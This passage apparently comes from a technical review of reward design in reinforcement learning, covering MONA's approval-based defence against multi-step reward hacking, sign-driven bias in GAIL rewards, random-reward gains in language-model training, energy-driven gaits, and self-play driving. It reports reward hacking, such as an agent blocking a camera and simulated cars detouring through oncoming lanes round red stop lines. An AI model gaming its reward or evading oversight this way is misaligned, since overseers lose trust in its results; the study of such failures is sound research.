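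Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the possible downside with a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move looked like a blunder to expert players but proved to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. The final result in Go is a reliable reward, so discouraging such moves would weaken the program's play with no benefit in return. When the final reward is easy to manipulate, an incomprehensible plan with a high return could be either brilliant or an exploit, and giving up both may be worthwhile.

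An overseer doesn't have to be perfect. If its approval equals the value function of the best policy, an agent that looks only one step ahead acts optimally. If it equals an expert's value function, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In the camera environment, moderate errors in the approval were tolerable if the agent had a somewhat longer horizon. With very large errors, MONA avoided the exploit less reliably than with no approval.

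Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) point out in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* that a score based only on the latest tool result can miss earlier evidence that changes an action's value. They trained models to decide when to make another tool call and when to answer. Step rewards and outcome rewards led to different decisions, and bringing the step rewards closer to the preferences that maximise the outcome changed the decisions accordingly.

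Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one has had limited success so far. Heath trained two classifiers for the camera environment, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict the exploit, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best run had no exploits, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. That run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to exploit it, so this result is only weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

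In the comments on the blog post, one reader worried that an agent might learn actions that impress the overseer but accomplish nothing. A reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking "Book", so the agent would be slow but would still book the table. The reply also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which would prevent many simple mistakes while still hiding the final outcome.

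Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for agents whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most exploits.

### Between one step and the whole episode

A designer can also count the next few rewards in full and use the overseer's approval for everything after that. In the camera environment, counting rewards over a longer horizon generally made the agent more capable but also more likely to use the exploit. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could have a longer horizon and still avoid the exploit.

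Extending the horizon doesn't always improve the result. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path and earns 91 in total. An agent that counts the first two compares −9 with 9, so it takes the second path and earns −91. An agent that counts all three takes the first path.

The safest useful horizon is long enough for legitimate preparation to lead to reward, but too short for any exploit to. Such a horizon exists only if every exploit takes longer to produce reward than the preparation does, and a designer usually doesn't know how long an undiscovered exploit would take.

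## Imitation scores produced by the sign of the reward

A designer who has recordings of an expert can reward an agent at each step for resembling the expert's actions. The sign of the reward alone can produce part of the agent's score, whatever the recordings contain, through the survival bias or termination bias described earlier. A score close to the expert's is therefore not enough evidence that the agent learned by imitation.

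### Rewarding an agent for passing as the expert

The best-known method of this kind is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It trains a classifier, called the discriminator, alongside the agent's policy. Given a state and an action, the classifier estimates the probability D that the pair comes from the expert's recordings rather than the agent's attempts. Steps with a higher D give the agent a higher reward, so it learns to act in ways the classifier mistakes for the expert's, while the classifier learns to detect the remaining differences. If the agent comes to behave exactly like the expert, the classifier cannot tell the two apart, and D is 0.5 everywhere.

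Behavioural cloning, the simpler alternative, fits a policy directly to the expert's recorded actions. GAIL needs fewer recordings but much more training in the simulator. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 200 recorded steps can be enough for GAIL on most of the standard simulated robots, but training may take 25 million simulator steps.

Researchers commonly use three formulas to turn D into a reward:

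| Reward | Sign | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | Positive | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | Negative | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1−D), the sum of the other two | Either | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards increase with D, so steps that look more like the expert's earn more. But when the classifier can't tell the agent's steps from the expert's, the positive reward becomes a fixed bonus of 0.69 per step, the negative reward becomes a fixed penalty of the same size, and the two-sided reward becomes zero.

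### A classifier that has learned nothing

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could score from the sign of the reward alone. They combined the positive reward with an untrained classifier that gave 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent earned the same bonus on every step and received no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved with demonstrations.

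A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a fixed bonus at each step rewards staying upright. In the standard version of the task, the official score also includes 1 point for each step the robot stays up, for at most 1,000 steps. An agent that only stood still would score about 1,000, which is about a third of the expert's score, so a score that high is not evidence that a GAIL agent has learned to imitate the expert.

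The comparison with cloning is less striking than it sounds, because Kostrikov and colleagues followed earlier work and kept only every 20th step of each recording to make imitation harder. They note that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when the recordings are complete.

### Why a positive reward can prevent finishing

The same bonus is harmful when the expert's aim is to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues give a three-state example in which the expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The agent can also step back from the middle to the start, which earns roughly nothing because the expert never does it.

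Let r₁ be the reward for moving from the start to the middle, and r₂ the reward for moving from the middle to the goal. The returns are:

- **Expert's path:** r₁ + γr₂
- **Path with one loop:** r₁ + 0 + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂

The expert's path has the higher return only if

r₁ < r₂ × (1 − γ²)/γ

At γ = 0.99, the expert's path is better only if r₁ is less than about 2% of r₂, and a well-trained classifier won't produce such a small ratio. The move from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping agent's, so D is 1/2 and r₁ is 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and r₂ is 1.10. That makes r₁ 63% of r₂, and the looping path returns 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's path. With these rewards, the expert's path is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

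A perfect classifier doesn't solve the problem, as Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) show in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. Suppose the classifier gives a reward of R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action. The agent follows the expert until one step before the goal. It can then finish, which earns R and ends the episode, or it can alternate between a wrong action and a right one forever. From that point, looping earns

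γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = R × γ/(1 − γ²)

Looping is worth at least R, the value of finishing, whenever γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means γ ≥ 0.618. This threshold doesn't depend on R or on the length of the path. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

### Grid worlds with one exit or several

Jena and colleagues tested these predictions in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal, which in DoorKey requires finding a key and unlocking a door. In the other three, an episode can also end early without success. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode.

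The agents learned from 1,000 recordings of about ten steps each. The table gives success rates over 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. "Fixed" means the classifier stayed at 0.5, so the agent learned nothing from the recordings.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
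| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, fixed | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Two-sided | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |

With the positive reward, episodes always ran until the time limit, as the calculation predicts. Agents given the fixed penalty solved Empty perfectly, so a perfect score there is no evidence that an agent has learned from the expert. They did much worse on DoorKey, where an agent has to complete several steps before it can leave, and never succeeded in RedBlueDoors. Jena and colleagues explain that in GoToDoor, the penalty makes the agent go to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time (their text gives a success rate of 25%, but their table gives 38%).

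When the reward was negative, the trained classifier raised success from 0% to 83% in RedBlueDoors and from 25% to 100% in DoorKey. The fixed version is the right baseline for measuring this contribution because it includes everything the agent can gain from the sign of the reward.

### Two repairs and their limits

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), changes what happens after an episode ends. Ordinary GAIL implicitly gives a reward of 0 from then on. DAC adds an imaginary state that the agent enters at the end and never leaves, and the classifier learns a reward for that state too. If this reward is rₐ, ending the episode adds

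γrₐ + γ²rₐ + … = γrₐ/(1 − γ)

to the reward for the last step. In the three-state example, suppose the classifier can't distinguish the agent's finished state from the expert's, so rₐ is also 0.69. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path now returns 69.7 and the path with a loop returns 69.0. Finishing no longer stops the rewards, so the agent has nothing to gain from the unrewarded step back.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People had recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. An agent with the positive reward and no learned terminal reward failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. DAC as published also uses the two-sided reward, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of the terminal reward.

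DAC marks the final state with a flag and sets all its other features to zero, so every ending looks the same. An agent that opens the wrong door in GoToDoor ends up in the same imaginary state as the expert. DAC's 26% success rate on that task is about what choosing a door at random would give. But Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC with a different learning algorithm, so the original might have done better.

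They recommend using the two-sided reward on its own. With a perfect classifier, it gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other, so each wrong step in a loop loses more reward than the right step after it can regain. An early exit also ends with −R, while the expert's path ends with R. In the three worlds with several exits, agents trained with this reward succeeded in 58, 55 and 58 of 60 episodes, compared with 56, 50 and 51 for the negative reward. The two-sided reward did better in all three worlds, but the results come from only three training runs.

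The argument for the two-sided reward depends on the classifier recognising each expert action even when a beginner takes it. In practice, a classifier can easily tell an unskilled agent from an expert early in training, so D is low almost everywhere and the two-sided reward is mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents often respond by ending the episode early.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) provides evidence of this on standard simulated robots. It compared eight reward formulas using GAIL, with five recordings per task and five training runs for each combination. The table shows scores for five of the formulas, where a score of 1 is about the expert's level.

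| Reward | Range | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 0 and above | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| D² | 0 to 1 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| exp(D) | 1 to 2.72 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0 and below | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| log D − log(1−D) | Any | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The reward formula makes almost no difference on HalfCheetah and Reacher, but it determines whether the agent learns at all on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. In the standard versions of these tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher episodes always run for the same number of steps, while Ant, Hopper and Walker2d episodes end if the robot falls or leaves a healthy posture. This is what we would expect if the sign of the reward affects learning through episode length.

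Wang's finding that the positive reward works surprisingly well is compatible with Kostrikov and colleagues' results, although Wang concludes that they conflict. Kostrikov and colleagues also found that a positive reward suits tasks where the robot has to survive. A reward needs more than a positive sign to work well, however. With exp(D), every step earns at least 1, even if it looks nothing like the expert's, and Wang suspects that this harms the early stages of training.

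### Tests that expose the bias

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two very small tasks to detect this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until ten steps have passed, or leave through an exit after its second move. Each step gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert stays in the first task and leaves in the second. The imitating agent sees recordings of the expert but not the rewards. A method that imitates the expert should pass both tests, but one driven by the sign of its own reward will pass only one.

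Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL, with 15 training runs each. The two from the libraries Stable Baselines and *imitation* matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third, by Justin Fu, did the reverse. All three are presented as GAIL, so a GAIL score is hard to interpret unless the reward formula is given with it.

Another option is to use tasks where every episode has the same length, so that a fixed reward can't favour any policy. This makes high scores on HalfCheetah much better evidence of imitation than equally high ones on Hopper. Episodes in the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies, also normally run for a fixed 1,000 steps. *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues, 2021) used the suite to test a GAIL variant that uses the expert's observations but not its actions. The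 variant performed about as well as the paper's own method, which came close to the experts, so adversarial imitation can work without help from the episode's length. It did less well than the paper's method when irrelevant features were added to the observations.

### Random rewards for language models

Researchers have also tested uninformative rewards on language models. GRPO cancels out any fixed reward, so they give each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Every answer then has the same expected reward, so no policy is better than any other, whereas the fixed bonus on Hopper makes staying upright the best policy. If the model still improves, the improvement must come from what it could already do and how the algorithm updates it.

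*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later covered a wider range of models and problems. The gains below are in percentage points.

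| Model and test | Accuracy before | Gain, random rewards | Gain, correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 (Wu, Wang and colleagues) | 40.8% | +16.7 | +30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation puzzles (Wu, Wang and colleagues) | 27.2% | +26.4 | +55.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 (Wu, Wang and colleagues) | 32.5% | −5.7 | +6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation puzzles (Wu, Wang and colleagues) | 60.4% | +8.8 | +15.6 |
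| OLMo-2-7B at the end of pretraining, new arithmetic problems (Mao and colleagues) | 2.5% | +4.3 | +79.5 |

Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the limit applies. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks its increase. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the increases for less likely tokens, so the model's existing tendencies grow stronger. Qwen2.5-Math already wrote code as part of its reasoning (without running it) in 65% of answers, and after training with uninformative or wrong rewards it did so in more than 90%.

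Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But the ordinary part averages out under random rewards, while a small correction in a consistent direction can build up, so the difference in size doesn't settle the matter. Their experiments are more persuasive. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

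A second explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the model, it reproduced none. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, it improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain.

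Some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also comes from formatting. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the base Qwen models did much worse when the question was wrapped in the official chat template, so a test with the template underestimates their starting ability. In experiments by Wu, Wang and colleagues, rewarding Qwen2.5-7B only for formatting its answers correctly raised its MATH-500 score to 55.3%, almost as high as the 57.5% it reached with random rewards.

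Neither memorisation nor format fully explains the gains from random rewards on the Operation puzzles. Neither model could complete any truncated puzzle word for word, yet both improved, and Qwen gained 26.4 points from random rewards but only 10 from a format reward. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that random rewards help when a model can already solve the task in some attempts. On most of the other logic puzzles, where the models were weak, random rewards gave little or no benefit, while correct rewards still worked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also reports large gains for Qwen3-8B from rewarding incorrect answers, although that model shows weaker signs of having memorised the problems than Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

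Chen and colleagues agree that stronger models benefit more. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 updates, before training without clipping became unstable. They present this as evidence against memorisation, but also say that both the Llama base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500.

The theory measures how much credit random rewards take away from correct answers. If n of G attempts are correct, the expected loss is n(G−n)/G. With 16 attempts, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But correct answers would have received the same amount of credit from accurate rewards, so their expected credit under random rewards is zero however strong the model is. The theory can explain why strong models suffer less disruption, but not why they improve.

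Mao and colleagues compared the effect of random rewards on saved versions of one model, OLMo-2-7B, using newly generated arithmetic problems. The rewards achieved little with the version saved at the end of general pretraining, but after a further 5 billion tokens of more selective data, they raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs reached 59% to 77.5% and accounted for most of that gain. Across 12 versions from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10. This variation may be why Wu, Zhang and colleagues saw unstable training on similar problems.

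Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of its answers by training the versions from just before and just after this change on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. The later version gained more whichever version had written the answers, gaining 4.5 points against 0.6 in one case and 13.7 against 2.9 in the other. Both were trained on the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so that number can't explain the difference.

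In another experiment, they replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve. When they kept the instruction to show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model may have learned to use arithmetic skills it already had, or to produce its answers more reliably. Mao and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, also describes the cause of these gains as unresolved.

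## Human-like walking and driving from reward terms alone

An agent can learn to move like a person or an animal without recordings to copy, if the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the one people or animals use. Researchers have tested this with simulated bodies, real robots and simulated traffic. A few reward terms for speed and effort can produce recognisable gaits. Agents that learn to drive without human data avoid collisions well but often ignore customs that human drivers rely on.

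### Gaits from an energy cost

Horses walk, trot and gallop at different speeds, and each gait takes the least energy over its own range of speeds. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested whether an energy cost would lead a robot to similar gaits. They used the A1, a small four-legged robot with 12 motors, and this reward for each step:

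r = 20v\* − 20|v − v\*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04P

Here v is the forward speed, v\* is the target speed, and P is the motor power (torque times joint speed, summed over all 12 motors). The first term is a survival bonus. A robot that stands still gains 20v\* from the bonus and loses the same amount for missing the target speed, so it earns nothing. At the target speed, the robot keeps the full bonus, and the energy penalty determines how it should move its legs.

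No term in the reward refers to feet or gaits. Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three speeds and got three different gaits. Each gait had the same order of footfalls in simulation as on the real robot.

| Target speed | Gait | Energy per metre, learned and programmed gaits | Froude number, robot | Sheep | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot after another | 30.7 and 87.0 | 0.059 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
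| 0.9 m/s | Trot, in diagonal pairs | 41.2 and 77.2 | 0.316 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, airborne for about half of each cycle | 90.7 and 93.9 | 1.110 | 1.10 | 1.70 |

Biologists compare animals of different sizes using the Froude number, v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is hip height. The animal figures are for speeds at which sheep and horses change gait. The close match with sheep is weak evidence that the robot moves like one, because the number depends only on speed and leg length, and Fu and colleagues chose the robot's speeds. The more important finding is that the robot used roughly the gait a sheep would use at a comparable speed. At the highest speed, the gaits are only approximately alike, because the robot's bounce resembles a gallop but isn't one.

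A policy trained on rougher ground took irregular steps on rocks and loose planks, as animals do. But when Fu and colleagues trained a single policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds even though that used more energy. They had to train three policies separately for different speeds and then combine them.

### Walking with muscles

A human body is harder to control than the A1 because many combinations of muscles can produce the same movement. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained four simulated human bodies with the reward

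r = r_speed − c_effort − c_pain

The speed term is exp(−(v − 1.2)²) below the target of 1.2 metres per second and 1 above it. Standing still earns 0.24 per step and walking at half the target speed earns 0.70. The other terms are:

- **Effort:** α × (muscle activity)³, plus charges for abrupt changes in the muscle signals and for the number of active muscles.
- **Pain:** charges for forcing a joint past its limit and for any force on a foot above 1.2 times body weight.

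Without the pain term, an agent could do well on the effort term by over-extending its knee and letting the joint's mechanical limit hold the leg straight. This takes little muscle activity but would injure a person.

Training collapsed when the effort weight α was large from the start, and a small α didn't lead to efficient walking. Schumacher and colleagues therefore adjusted α according to the agent's performance. Their algorithm keeps a running average of the agent's return on the speed task, raising α while the average is above a threshold and lowering it while the average is below. Each time the average rises above the threshold, the algorithm makes later adjustments smaller. It also recalculates the effort penalty for stored experience with the current α, so that old and new experience stay comparable.

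Human likeness was measured as the share of the gait cycle in which the agent's average movement stayed within one standard deviation of the mean from recordings of people walking.

| Body | Muscles | Match with human data | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0918, moves in two dimensions | 18 | 0.67 | 10.4 m |
| H1622 | 22 | 0.73 | 5.6 m |
| H2190 | 90 | 0.50 | 10.6 m |
| MyoLeg | 80 | 0.43 | – |

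On the simplest body, a hand-designed controller based on human reflexes matched the recordings about as well (0.68) but covered only 2.5 metres on uneven ground, which neither controller had been trained on.

Schumacher and colleagues did not train the policies on human recordings, but they tuned the fixed weights in the effort and pain terms to make the policies match those recordings more closely. They then reported the most human-like policy saved during ten training runs, so their match figures are a best case, not an independent test. However, using the same weights for all four bodies limited how closely the tuning could fit any one of them.

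MyoLeg has fewer muscles than H2190 but matches human walking less closely, so the number of muscles doesn't fully explain the poorer results. MyoLeg also runs in a different simulator, with rigid tendons and simpler contact between foot and ground. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that such details of the body may matter as much as the reward. When they rewarded running speed instead, the agents often crossed their legs and knocked them together to hop, until a penalty for self-collision stopped this.

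### One reward, several gaits

The starting posture can determine which gait an agent learns. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards*, trained a body with 120 muscles to move forward, stay upright and use little energy. When every episode began with both feet on the ground, the agent learned to jump forward with both feet together. When episodes began with one leg raised, it learned to walk. Schumacher and colleagues also started their agents with one leg raised, so both projects gave the agent a hint outside the reward.

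The timing of the energy reward also mattered. When Kim and Lee penalised energy use at every time step, their agent walked only four or five steps. With a single reward at the end, based on energy used per metre, it fell without moving forward. It walked stably when they used the per-step penalty first and the final reward later. With no energy reward, the agent fell at once, which suggests the early penalty guides exploration towards useful movements. Unlike a human, even the successful agent didn't swing its arms, and the front of its foot touched the ground first.

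In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) tilted gravity by 5 degrees early in training, which pulled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid forward with about 9% of its weight. The idea came from simple unpowered machines that can walk down a gentle slope. They also added temporary rewards for forward progress and low motor work, then continued training under normal gravity with only the standard reward.

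Over five training runs, robots trained this way used 6.8% to 15.2% less energy per metre than those trained on the standard reward throughout. Comparisons with matching rewards showed that the tilt itself contributed to the saving. Ordinary training had therefore missed a more economical gait. On the real robot, the saving was only 4.5%, within the variation between trials, but it was 16.3% when training also rewarded resemblance to human motion recordings.

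Choi and colleagues also explain why moving like a human isn't necessarily efficient for a robot. Human tendons store and return energy, but the robot's motors don't, so the same movement can require different amounts of work from each.

A simple physical model can also guide the agent. In *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, Liu and Lau (2025) found that a reward for speed alone often gave a simulated humanoid a jerky or unstable gait. They first trained a much simpler body, a weight on two springy legs, to move at a target speed. They then used a classifier like the one in GAIL to reward the humanoid for moving its feet and centre of mass in a similar way. The humanoid's gait became stable and symmetrical at 1 and 4 metres per second. This is imitation, but it uses demonstrations from another agent instead of human movement.

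### Learning to drive among copies

In self-play, an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself, so its partners improve as it does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained drivers this way in a simulator called Gigaflow, without recordings of human driving. One small neural network controlled up to 150 road users in each of 38,400 simulated worlds. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days of training on eight graphics processors.

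The reward has nine terms. The agent gains reward for reaching waypoints and the destination, making progress, staying centred in a lane, and pointing the right way. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and each time step.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues vary most of the reward weights from agent to agent and give each agent its own weights as an input. A single policy can therefore drive cautiously or aggressively, and every agent has to cope with other drivers whose weights it can't see. A few agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, or brake for no reason.

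Two details counter the agents' impatience. The time penalty stops when a car is stationary, so waiting at a junction isn't penalised directly. Red lights last at most 10 seconds during training, because discounting lowers the value of rewards that come after a long wait. Each step lasts 0.3 seconds, so if γ were 0.99, a 10-second wait would reduce the value of all later rewards by 28%, and a one-minute wait would reduce it by 87%. Faced with a one-minute wait, an agent might do better to run the light and accept the penalty. In tests, agents trained with these short lights still waited at much longer ones.

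The trained policy beat the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks, two of which use scenes recorded on real roads. In a simulated city, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, although every other driver was a copy of the policy set to drive safely. It scored 0.62 on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which tests how closely simulated traffic matches recorded human driving, and beat several models trained on human data.

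Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, and it is short for such a complex task. It still includes terms for lanes and red lights, which encode traffic rules, so the agents relied on human knowledge even though they learned without human recordings.

### A way round the red light

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed the same approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the result in a real car. Their reward includes these terms, most with weights that vary between agents. Each step lasts a tenth of a second.

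| Event | Reward at the largest weight |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road | −1 × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) |
| Crossing a red stop line | −1 |
| Accelerating or braking too hard, or cornering too fast | −0.01 per step |
| Driving one metre from the preferred lane position | about −0.002 per step |
| Facing directly against the traffic | about −0.025 per step |
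| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | +0.00025 per step |

On the main test routes of the CARLA driving simulator, their two models scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. CARLA multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls when the car breaks rules. The model that scored 29 completed 84% of each route on average, but its factor was 0.41, compared with 0.95 for Gigaflow, so broken rules account for most of the gap.

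Some of these violations occurred because CARLA and the training reward defined running a red light differently. CARLA penalises a car if the light changes after it has crossed the line but before it is fully inside the junction, and the training reward didn't. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations and estimated that 84% were of this kind.

The other 16% were reward hacking. A stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so the car moved into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line to avoid the penalty. At the largest weights, which Sisask and colleagues used for testing, the penalty for facing the traffic for two seconds was about 0.5, half the penalty for crossing the line. Waiting incurs neither penalty, but it delays the next waypoints. Half of the agents in training had an alignment weight of at most a tenth of the maximum, so their penalty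 for the detour was at most 0.05. Sisask and colleagues suggest also penalising cars for driving through a junction on red. They can't explain why Gigaflow, with what seems to be a similar reward, has so few red-light violations.

The comparison with Gigaflow doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Sisask and colleagues' networks are a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on 57 and 630 years of driving, compared with about 9,500 for Gigaflow. Gigaflow was also trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps.

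### Half an hour of human driving

Instead of adding more reward terms, a designer can use a little human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave agents only +1 for reaching their destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a separate policy to copy a small sample of human driving. They then trained the agents from scratch through self-play, with a penalty for straying from that policy's choices.

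The table shows results on 10,000 new scenes in which every other road user follows a recorded human path. An at-fault collision is one that the tested car caused. "Success" means reaching the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Off the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with human data | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
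| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with human data | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding thirty minutes of driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The remaining at-fault collisions were also less severe, with the share above 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the car left the road more often, and its overall success rate hardly changed. Imitation alone with the same amount of data did far worse, so most of the driving skill must come from self-play.

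The recorded road users can't react to the tested car, so these results are only a rough guide to driving among people. Even the agents described as using no human driving data started from recorded positions and drove towards recorded destinations. On the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate for agents using human data rose to 2.1–2.8%.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) guided self-play with a larger model of human driving, trained on the full Waymo dataset. It tested a per-step reward that was higher for actions the model considered likely, and a penalty when the agent's action probabilities differed from the model's. With a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for accidents, realism on the Waymo test was 0.70. Adding the per-step reward changed this to 0.69, and adding the penalty instead raised it to 0.73. Chang and colleagues suggest that the per-step reward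 helps little because people act in many different ways in the same situation. With the penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching the goal slightly improved realism.

Realism scores from different projects aren't directly comparable. Plain self-play scored 0.68 in Cornelisse and colleagues' tests and 0.71 in Chang and colleagues' main comparison, both higher than Gigaflow's 0.62. The test measures how closely an agent matches what one driver did, not whether it drove reasonably. In one scene, an agent that safely drove straight on got a low score because the recorded car had turned into a car park.

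Some researchers prefer to avoid human data altogether. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that an earlier method limits exploration in self-play by tying behaviour to recordings of people. *SHRED* (2026) instead gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists their own rewards, goals and ways of moving.

### Physics, customs and pace

These results may arise because physics and energy leave few good ways to walk, while many driving customs are arbitrary. Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same time, one on the left and one on the right. If only one goes, it earns 1 and the car that waits earns 0.9. If both go, they crash and earn −1 each, and if both wait, they earn 0. "The car on the right goes first" and "the car on the left goes first" both give an average of 0.95, so the reward favours neither rule. Self-play may settle on left-first. If the agent then meets human drivers who use right-first, it crashes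 when it is on the left and gets stuck when it is on the right, for an average of −0.5.

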